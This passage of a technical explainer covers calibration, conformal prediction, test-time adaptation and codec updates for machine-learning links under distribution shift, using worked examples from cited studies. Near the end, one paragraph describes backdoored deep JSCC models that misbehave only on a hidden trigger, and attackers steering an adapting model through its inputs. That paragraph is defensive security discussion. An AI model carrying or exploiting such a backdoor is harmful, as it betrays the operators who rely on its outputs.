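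Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens to such a correction when conditions change after fitting. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways at five strengths each. For a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. The table gives the calibration error across the shifted test sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

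| Test data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling still helped on photographs, but calibration error grew quickly as the shift increased. On advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked best on the photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

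These networks, from 2019, tended to be overconfident. Many newer ones are underconfident on familiar images, as described earlier, and correcting this can make them overconfident after a shift. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but reports 80% confidence. A temperature of 0.63 raises its confidence to 90%. A severe shift then lowers both its accuracy and its raw confidence to 75%. The raw confidence is now correct, but the old temperature raises it to 85%.

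Hekler and colleagues measured this effect. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, temperature scaling cut the error of ConvNeXt, a newer network, from 0.094 to 0.016. For EVA, another newer network, temperature scaling increased the error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. More flexible corrections did not prevent these increases.

In the largest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners and new locations. They found that methods designed specifically for shifts did not necessarily beat simpler ones. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the set used for fitting the correction helped most, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images.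 Averaging several models remained one of the best options, and it worked better when each model was calibrated first. Models built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

None of this guarantees a good result at a particular junction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and tested it on images with added cloud. At a middle level of cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to give better confidence estimates on mathematics problems. Calibration also improved on two sets of questions outside mathematics, but noticeable errors remained.

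An engineer without new labels can choose the temperature by comparing models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adjusts a general-purpose model until its predictions on the live data resemble those of a model trained for the task. The method is only as reliable as the task-trained model's confidence, which tends to be somewhat too high under a shift.

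Fresh labels are a safer basis for recalibration. The 554 labelled frames from the audit described earlier could also be used to refit the temperature, which is a single parameter. The new value would still suit only the conditions of the audit.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

If only the class frequencies have changed, an engineer can correct the probabilities without any new labels. Suppose a detector flags 90% of occupied crossings and 10% of empty ones. In training, 10% of crossings were occupied. In operation, the detector flags 26% of frames. If π is the share of crossings now occupied,

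0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26,

which gives π = 0.20. The engineer then multiplies the probability of each class by its new frequency divided by its old one, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The factor is 0.20/0.10 = 2 for "occupied" and 0.80/0.90 = 0.889 for "empty". A score of 0.50 for "occupied" therefore becomes

(0.50 × 2) / (0.50 × 2 + 0.50 × 0.889) = 0.69.

With 500 independent frames, the flagged share has a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error of the π estimate is that figure divided by 0.8, the difference between the detector's two flag rates, or about 2.5 points. With a weak detector that flags 55% of occupied crossings and 45% of empty ones, it would be about 22 points, which makes the correction useless.

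The method assumes label shift and well-calibrated original scores. Suppose the share of occupied crossings is still 10%, but wet road markings have raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 18.9%. The detector again flags 26% of frames, so the engineer makes the same correction. In training, half of the flagged crossings were occupied. If the detector gives every flagged frame a score of 0.50, the correction raises it to 0.69, which would be right under label shift. But only 35% of the crossings flagged on the wet road are occupied, so the correction should have lowered the score to 0.35.

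As with the earlier accuracy estimates, flag rates alone can't separate these cases unless the observed rate is impossible under label shift. Under label shift, this detector must flag between 10% and 90% of frames, so a large sample with 5% flagged would rule it out. Otherwise, checking about 50 flagged frames by hand would normally be enough to tell 69% from 35%.

### Sets with a guaranteed coverage rate

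Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It uses the same ranking idea as the conformal test martingales described earlier. It also works with a poorly calibrated classifier because it uses scores only to rank answers.

The engineer takes n labelled calibration frames and gives each a strangeness score s, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. If the permitted miss rate is α, the threshold q is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new frame x, the set is

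C(x) = { every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q }.

With 99 calibration frames and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If conditions are unchanged, the new frame's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q. If q is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. For example, if the classifier gives 55% to a pedestrian, 30% to a cyclist and 15% to an empty crossing, the operator sees "pedestrian or cyclist".

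The 90% coverage is an average over frames and over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration frames, the coverage from any one sample typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. Coverage can also differ between groups. If 80% of frames are from the day, the sets can meet the 90% target by containing the right answer for 95% of day frames and 70% of night frames.

### Weighted sets for a change in inputs

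Now suppose that half of the live frames are from the night. The old threshold covers 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5% of frames. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues restore the target by giving each calibration frame a weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of its probability in operation to its probability in calibration. Its share of the total is

p_i = w(x_i) / ( w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x) ),

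where x is the new frame. The threshold is the lowest score q at which the shares of all calibration frames with scores up to q add up to at least 1 − α. If they never reach 1 − α, the set includes every possible answer.

Each night frame now has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each day frame has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If 2% of day frames and 18% of night frames have scores above 0.9, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 brings coverage back to 90%. The frame that got "pedestrian or cyclist" now gets all three answers, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help the operator.

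Like the weighted monitor described earlier, this method needs correct weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and labels. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), every kind of live input must also be possible in the calibration data. For example, if the calibration set has no snow, weighting cannot correct for snow in the live inputs. Engineers also have to estimate the weights, and estimation errors weaken the guarantee.

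Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration frames, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. This number is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². For 800 day frames and 200 night frames with the weights above, the estimate is 640 instead of 1,000, so coverage varies more between calibration samples.

The same approach works for label shift, where *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead sets the weights from the ratio of new to old class frequencies.

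Engineers can bound the loss of coverage even when nobody can specify the shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes such a bound based on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. The change from 20% to 50% night frames has a distance of 0.3, so a simple version of the bound guarantees only 60% coverage, far below the actual 82.5%.

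In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate on unlabelled live data by using the classifier's own predictions as labels, adding some randomness where the classifier is uncertain. In their image tests, this recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The predictions are poor substitutes for labels when the classifier is confidently wrong, so the method needs a limit on how far each class can change in appearance.

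### Adapting after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference does not need to know what has shifted, but it needs to learn the right answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès proposed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The system keeps a working miss rate α_t and updates it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where α is the intended miss rate, γ is a small step size, and e_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t from 0.100 to 0.091, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A correct set raises α_t to 0.101. The two changes balance when one set in ten misses.

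This gives a guarantee for any shift. Adding up T updates shows that the average miss rate differs from α by |α_{T+1} − α_1|/(γT). The working rate can't drift far outside 0 to 1, because at 0 the set includes every answer and at 1 it is empty. In this example, the difference is at most 9 percentage points after 1,000 frames and 0.9 after 10,000. At 20 labels a day, 10,000 frames would take 500 days. A larger γ shortens the wait but makes set sizes fluctuate more.

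*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it covers only the average miss rate over the stream. A system that showed every possible answer for nine frames and none for the tenth would also have a miss rate of 10%.

### A conformal radio link

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *Conformal Semantic Communication*, apply weighted conformal prediction to a semantic link. Their method, Weighted Conformal Semantic Communication (WCSC), addresses a change in fading by calculating the weights from channel state information, the receiver's estimate of how the channel is altering the signal.

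The weights assume that a given channel state causes the same errors as before and that only the frequency of each state changes. This is plausible if the images, encoder and decoder stay the same. But the weights can't correct for snow in the images, or for a switch to Laplace noise that leaves the estimated channel state the same.

Batra and colleagues claim exact coverage for a finite calibration set. They also derive an error bound that depends on how accurately the system estimates the weights, so the exact guarantee presumably applies when the weights are known. They also claim that the coverage target is impossible to meet below a critical SNR. This must assume a limit on the size of the prediction sets, because a set containing every class meets any target, even with no signal.

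They tested WCSC on CIFAR-10 and ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes, under three models of fading. They report that it kept its coverage where every comparison method failed. The abstract gives no coverage rates or set sizes, so the practical benefit is hard to judge.

The study is probably a workshop paper, although it is listed on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The schedule for *The 2nd Workshop of AI4NextG* (2026) at ICML lists the study's six researchers twice, without titles. The previous edition, *Workshop on AI and ML for Next-Generation Wireless Communications and Networking* (2025), reviewed papers of up to six pages but published no formal proceedings. The results therefore need independent confirmation.

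In *Distribution-Free Adaptive Modulation and Coding via Online Conformal Inference under Non-Stationary Fading*, the same group applies the adaptive method to a transmitter's choice of signal format and error-correcting code. At simulated speeds of 3 to 500 km/h, the miss rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the 10% target. The sets contained a single option 82.4% of the time, compared with 77.1% for ordinary conformal prediction. The adaptive method suits radio systems because a receiver quickly learns whether a block of data arrived intact, though it gets no such feedback when a pedestrian is missing from the picture.

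### Content that the encoder dropped

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a loss of evidence, where the input contains less information about the answer. Recalibration can make a system's confidence accurately reflect this loss, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

In example 2, if an audit found that 10% of lamps were faulty, the recalibrated system would report a 10% chance of a fault for every frame. Its calibration error would be zero, but the operator still couldn't tell which lamps to repair. With a 90% coverage target, a conformal set containing only "working" would be right for 90% of frames and miss every fault. With a 95% target, every set would have to contain both "working" and "faulty".

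## Updating the encoder, the decoder or the interface between them

Recalibration makes the probabilities attached to answers more accurate, but it doesn't correct wrong answers. To get more answers right, an engineer has to change what the models compute. The smallest change adjusts a few numbers inside one network, and the largest replaces both the encoder and the decoder.

### New normalisation statistics

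Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep each internal feature in a standard range. Such a layer computes

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. Suppose fog turns every value x of a feature into 0.5x + 1. The engineer can recompute the statistics from a batch of live frames, which gives a mean of 0.5μ + 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5σ. The layer's output is then exactly what it was before the fog. This step needs no labels.

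Recomputing the normalisation statistics causes errors when the content of the frames changes rather than their appearance. Suppose a feature averages +1 for occupied crossings and −1 for empty ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each, and the network classifies a crossing as occupied when the normalised value is above zero. Half of the training frames were occupied, so the training mean μ was 0. In a rush hour when 90% of frames are occupied, the live mean is 0.8, and subtracting it makes the network classify about 16% of occupied crossings as empty. If a batch of consecutive video frames all show people crossing, the mean is 1 and the network classifies half of the frames as empty.

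### Entropy minimisation

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes μ and σ and also adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. For each batch, it calculates the average entropy of the classifier's probabilities and changes γ and β slightly to reduce it. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but with classes in place of groups of answers. Low entropy means high confidence, and confident predictions are more often right. Adapting to a single frame would push all the probability onto the most likely class, so Tent adjusts parameters that a whole batch shares.

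The table gives error rates. The first two rows use the most severe level of artificial corruption, and the last two test a digit classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

| Test | No adaptation | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
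| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 71.3% | not given | 79.8% |

The new statistics account for most of the gain on the corrupted photographs. On ImageNet photographs with the same kinds of corruption, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with TENT.

In the last row, the starting model was already wrong on most house numbers, and TENT increased the error, probably by making the model more certain of its wrong answers.

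Entropy can also fall while a good model gets worse. Suppose a classifier labels all ten frames in a batch correctly. Seven have a score gap of 1 in favour of "empty" and three have a gap of 1 in favour of "occupied", so the average entropy is 0.58 nats. If adaptation can only shift every gap by the same amount, a shift of 3 towards "empty" lowers the average entropy to 0.17 nats, but the classifier now labels all ten frames "empty", a failure researchers call collapse.

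Collapse is common on long streams. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation methods on images whose corruption kept changing. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original state at regular intervals did at least as well as the best of them. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the same problem on long streams with other kinds of shift and with newer methods, in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the training targets.

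Accuracy drops sharply after each reset, so *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes resetting the model only when its predictions concentrate on a few classes, and resetting more layers when this collapse looks more severe. At the junction, this rule could trigger an unnecessary reset on a quiet night, when nearly every crossing really is empty.

TENT needs class probabilities, so it suits a link that answers the operator's question. A decoder that outputs an image can still use new normalisation statistics, but it needs another objective for TENT's second step.

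### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

A model that adapts can fail because its environment has changed or because the adaptation has damaged it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built a monitor for both cases. It tracks the average error since adaptation began and raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that this average exceeds the original model's error on reference data by more than a set tolerance.

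The monitor has no live labels, so it flags answers with low confidence and uses an identity that holds for any threshold:

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

Only the first term can be measured in operation. The monitor estimates the second from the labelled reference data and drops the third, which gives a lower limit on the error. For instance, if 25% of live answers are flagged and 5% of reference answers were flagged but right, the lower limit is 20%.

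This works only if any rise in the share of answers that are flagged but right is no larger than the share that are unflagged but wrong. Suppose fog lowers the model's confidence in many right answers, so that 12% of live answers are flagged but right and 3% are unflagged but wrong. If the true error rate is 16%, the supposed lower limit of 20% is too high. Schirmer and colleagues found that the condition held in nearly all their tests, but an engineer needs labelled live data to check it.

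TENT raises confidence over time, so the monitor recalculates its confidence threshold after every update, using 1,000 labelled reference examples. If the control room's display warns the operator whenever confidence is below 90%, TENT could gradually stop the warnings without improving the answers.

In tests with four adaptation methods, the monitor raised no alarm on unshifted photographs or on satellite images where the error remained within the tolerance. Under severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every method. The researchers also deliberately caused a collapse by making TENT's steps far too large, and the monitor detected it shortly after the model began giving every image the same label. These results used a setting that permits up to a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, which is high for a system that would take a camera offline. Low confidence was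 a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, and the distance from an input to the nearest class centre worked better for them.

### Translating one encoder's latents for another decoder

If the encoder and decoder come from different makers, both makers may be unwilling to change their models. An engineer can instead put a small translator, called an aligner, between the two models. Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues tested five aligners in *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025). They trained two encoder-decoder pairs that differed only in the random seed, then sent latents from the first pair's encoder to the second pair's decoder. Without an aligner, the decoder produced no meaningful picture.

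To fit an aligner, both sides encode the same images. Each image gives a pair of latents, x from the sender's encoder and y from the encoder that belongs with the receiver's decoder. The simplest aligner is a matrix F that turns x into something close to y. With N pairs stacked as columns of X and Y, and noise covariance Σ, the best matrix is

F = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + NΣ)⁻¹.

In the earlier example, an encoder update rotated a latent with two coordinates by just under six degrees. Without noise, two pairs pointing in different directions are enough to find the F that rotates it back. The latents in the experiment have 9,216 coordinates, so F has about 85 million entries, and determining it fully would take at least 9,216 pairs.

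Aligners that apply the same small filter across the whole latent had only 6,416 or 12,833 parameters. They achieved high picture quality with few pairs, probably because the encoders also use such filters. They also worked on full-size photographs after training on small ones. The matrix needed many more pairs but preserved the most detail on a very noisy channel. In a fifth method, which needs no fitting, both sides agree on a list of images in advance, and the sender describes each latent by its similarity to the latents of those images.

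An aligner can also correct for channel noise. When the encoder-decoder pairs were trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and the channel's ratio fell below 0 dB, four of the five aligners produced better images than the original matched pair, because the researchers had fitted the aligners to the actual noise.

The two encoders shared an architecture and training data, so different makers' models may be harder to align. Like any fit that minimises squared error, the matrix also shrinks low-variance signals the most when there is noise, even if those signals matter. In example 2, suppose a latent carries both overall brightness, with a variance of 4, and the signal lamp, with a variance of 0.04, and the noise variance is 0.25. Even if the two encoders already agree, the best F keeps 94% of the brightness value but only 14% of the lamp's. A fault of 0.5 reaches the decoder as 0.07, and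 the operator sees an almost normal lamp.

Pei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Diffusion Model-Enabled Low-Latency Semantic Communication*, use a similar layer for unfamiliar images. The transmitter learns a single-layer adapter from one or a few examples and sends its parameters to the receiver, which puts the adapter in front of its decoder. This changes both ends together but adds the parameters to the data that must be transmitted.

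### Adapting to the channel with pilot signals

A pilot signal is a sequence that the receiver knows in advance. If the transmitter sends a 1 and the receiver gets 0.5, the channel has halved the signal. In *Domain-Generalizable Semantic Communications With Pilot-Assisted Adaptation over Wireless Channels*, Chang, Piya and colleagues (2026) pass the received pilots to a small network that summarises the channel. A second network uses this summary to clean the latent before decoding. In operation, the system adapts by updating the summary while the weights stay fixed.

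A pilot contains no information about snow or a new street, so the design also adapts the transmitter. A network takes a few images from similar conditions and sets a scale and a shift for each internal feature, much like γ and β above. The researchers trained the link on CIFAR-10 photographs and four levels of added brightness, and tested it on a fifth, stronger level. The table gives classification accuracy at an SNR of 3 dB.

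| Link | Brightness levels seen in training | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 68.89% | 64.59% |
| Pilot module only | 69.92% | 65.71% |
| Image module only | 73.52% | 69.98% |
| Both | 86.78% | 81.22% |

The pilots alone add about one point. The two modules' separate gains total only 6 or 7 points, but together the modules add 17 to 18, and the paper does not explain the difference. The abstract claims an improvement of more than 18% in unseen scenarios, whereas the table gives 16.6 points for the new brightness level. The pilots had little to correct, because training and testing used the same simple Gaussian noise. No experiment tested them on an unfamiliar channel.

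### Changing the waveform instead of the model

Designers usually train these links with independent Gaussian noise. On a real OFDM link, the receiver estimates the channel and corrects for it, and the remaining errors are uneven and correlated. In *Train Once, Deploy Broadly*, Yoo, Ko and colleagues change the transmitted signal so that these errors look more like the training noise.

Their main tool is spreading, which mixes the latent's values before transmission and unmixes them afterwards. Suppose the channel adds errors with variances of 0.1 and 0.9 to two values, and the decoder is nine times as sensitive to errors in the second. Without spreading, the loss is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. Spreading gives both values an error variance of 0.5, which reduces the loss to 5. This protects against the worst case, but it can also increase the loss. If the larger error had fallen on the less sensitive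 value, the loss would have been 1.8 without spreading and 5 with it.

Yoo and colleagues also change the signal's phases and reorder its values, which breaks up correlations between neighbouring errors. Together, the changes improved PSNR by up to 0.9 dB (about 19% less squared error) without retraining. Tests with real radio equipment, 100 per configuration, showed the same trend as the simulations, which is useful evidence because the field relies mostly on simulated channels. The improvement is still much smaller than the 4 to 7 dB gaps in the earlier mismatch tests.

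In *Semantic Communications in the THz Band* (2026), a text link trained only on Gaussian noise did at least as well on fading channels as links trained on those channels. Performance depended on the noise left after correction, not the type of fading.

### Deciding when to update the whole codec

If none of these repairs is enough, the engineer has to retrain the encoder and decoder. Updating too rarely leaves an outdated codec in use, while updating too often overloads the server. Wang and colleagues, whose measurements of drift and picture quality appeared earlier, designed a drift-aware schedule to find the best update rate.

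The system first computes a drift score. It encodes training images and live images and measures the distance between their latents in four ways: between overall averages, position by position, channel by channel, and with extra weight on visually important regions. It compares each distance with its past values, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average of the four. A final adjustment shrinks small scores and stretches the differences between large ones. As printed, this adjustment can give a larger drift a lower score. If the upper range starts at 0.7 and the exponent is 0.5, a score of 0.69 stays the same but a score of 0.71 becomes 0.46.

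The second step uses a cubic curve to predict the loss of quality u(α) from the score α. The curve explained 76% of the variation in the data used to fit it (R² = 0.764) and 51% in the test data. Its typical error on the test data was 0.07, so when it predicts a loss of 10%, the actual loss could easily be 3% or 17%.

The third step defines staleness as u(α) multiplied by the time since the system generated the current update. If the predicted loss is 20% and that update is 10 hours old, the staleness is 2 hours.

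The last step chooses the update rate. Requests arrive at random and wait for one server. Let r be the request rate as a fraction of the highest rate the server can handle. Average staleness is then proportional to

1/r + r²/(1 − r) + 1.

The first term is the penalty for updating too rarely, and the second is the penalty for queueing. Their sum is 6.05 at r = 0.2, 5.45 at r = 0.8 and 3.48 at the best rate, r = 0.531. For updates at regular intervals, the best rate is r = 0.517.

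These fractions do not depend on the drift, but the number of updates does. The method assumes that stronger drift requires more computation per update, which lowers the highest update rate the server can handle. If the computation per update doubles, the schedule makes half as many updates. Engineers may be surprised that stronger drift leads to fewer updates.

Wang and colleagues report that their schedule reduced average staleness by 9.2% to 42.4% compared with five others. The largest reduction was against a fixed rate of r = 0.2, and it follows from the formula, which gives an average staleness of 3.48 for their schedule and 6.05 for the fixed rate. The 36.1% reduction against r = 0.8 also follows from the formula. Because the schedule is designed to minimise staleness, these percentages do not show that the pictures improved.

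The measure reflects meaning even less well. Its quality term comes from PSNR, which hardly changes when a distant pedestrian disappears. The measure resets whenever an update finishes, whether or not the new codec is better. It also depends on drift in the latents, so it would give no reason to update for the lamp faults in example 2. Replacing PSNR with task accuracy would make the measure reflect meaning better, but would require fitting a new curve with labelled data.

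### Brain-computer interfaces

People who build brain-computer interfaces have dealt with drifting input for years. In an implanted interface, electrodes record the activity of neurons, and a decoder turns it into cursor movements or text. The signals change because the electrodes shift slightly, scar tissue forms around them and individual neurons drop out of the recording. The neural activity also changes as the user learns or gets tired. Engineers can update only the decoder, because the user's brain and the electrodes act as the encoder.

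Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, developed a drift score called MINDFUL. It measures how far recent neural activity diverges from activity recorded when control was good, and it doesn't require data on what the user intended. Two people with paralysis of all four limbs used fixed decoders to move a cursor, one over 142 days and the other over 28. The score's correlation with changes in cursor performance was 0.93 for the first and 0.72 for the second. The squared correlations, 0.86 and 0.52, are similar to the R² values Wang and colleagues found for images (0.76 in fitting and 0.51 on test data). The evidence is limited to two people and one task.

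Once the score shows that control is deteriorating, the decoding system needs repair. In *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics*, Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues (2025) use an aligner that learns how neural activity normally changes from moment to moment. It then adjusts the mapping from new recordings until the latents follow the same patterns, while the movement decoder stays fixed. The method cannot use paired latents as Pannacci and colleagues did, because nobody can record today's neural activity with the electrodes as they were last month. In monkeys, the aligner kept decoding accurate for weeks to months without new labels.

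Other teams update the decoder continuously. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) worked with a participant who wrote by imagining handwriting. A language model corrected the decoded text, and the system trained the decoder on the corrected version. Accuracy stayed at 93.84% over 403 days.

*An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech system for a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. After 30 minutes of calibration data, it recognised 99.6% of words correctly from a vocabulary of 50. On the second day, it reached 90.2% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With further training data and regular updates, accuracy held at 97.5% over 8.4 months after the implant surgery. The man used the system in conversation for more than 248 hours.

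Users of these systems know what they meant to say and can see at once that a word is wrong. The junction link lacks this feedback because the control room operator does not know what was in front of the camera, so frequent updates there would need audits to provide it.

### How an update can do harm

Updating only one end can turn a small error into a large one. In example 1, brighter street lamps raised the mean brightness from 0 to 1, and the decoder's average error became −0.2. Suppose the camera's encoder now recomputes its normalisation and sends x − 1 instead of x. The decoder still multiplies what it receives by 0.8, so

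x̂ = 0.8(x − 1 + w).

The average error grows to −1.0, and the mean squared error rises from 0.24 to 1.20. The latents again have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as in training, so a shift test at the receiver would not detect the problem. If the decoder adds 1 to its output at the same time, the mean squared error falls to 0.20. Both ends should therefore switch versions together, and each packet should carry a version number so that the receiver can reject latents it cannot decode correctly.

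A model that learns from its own outputs can also reinforce its mistakes. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate during entropy minimisation, and notes that the developers of one method, EATA, found that learning from uncertain examples can reduce accuracy. EATA therefore updates the model only on low-entropy examples, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains. This filter still lets through mistakes made with high confidence. In an earlier example, a classifier was 97% sure a crossing was empty because the decoder had erased the pedestrian. That frame would pass the filter, and training on it would make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The language model in the handwriting study poses a related risk, since it may replace an unusual but correct word with a common one. Before installing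 an update, the engineer can compare it with the previous version on a fixed set of labelled frames that the system never learns from.

An update can also be malicious. *MROP* (2026) proposes a way to purify deep JSCC links that contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored model can pass the test on labelled frames because none of them contains the trigger, so the engineer also needs the records of software changes and data sources mentioned earlier. Those records offer little protection when the model adapts at test time, because an attacker can then influence what it learns by changing what the camera sees.

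In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such updates through predetermined change control plans. In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks the maker of an AI-enabled device to describe the planned changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each. For a scanner's reconstruction network, a plan might permit retraining on images from new hospitals if each version passes a fixed test of lesion detection. Such a plan suits periodic retraining better than a method like TENT, which produces a new model with every batch and leaves no time to test it.
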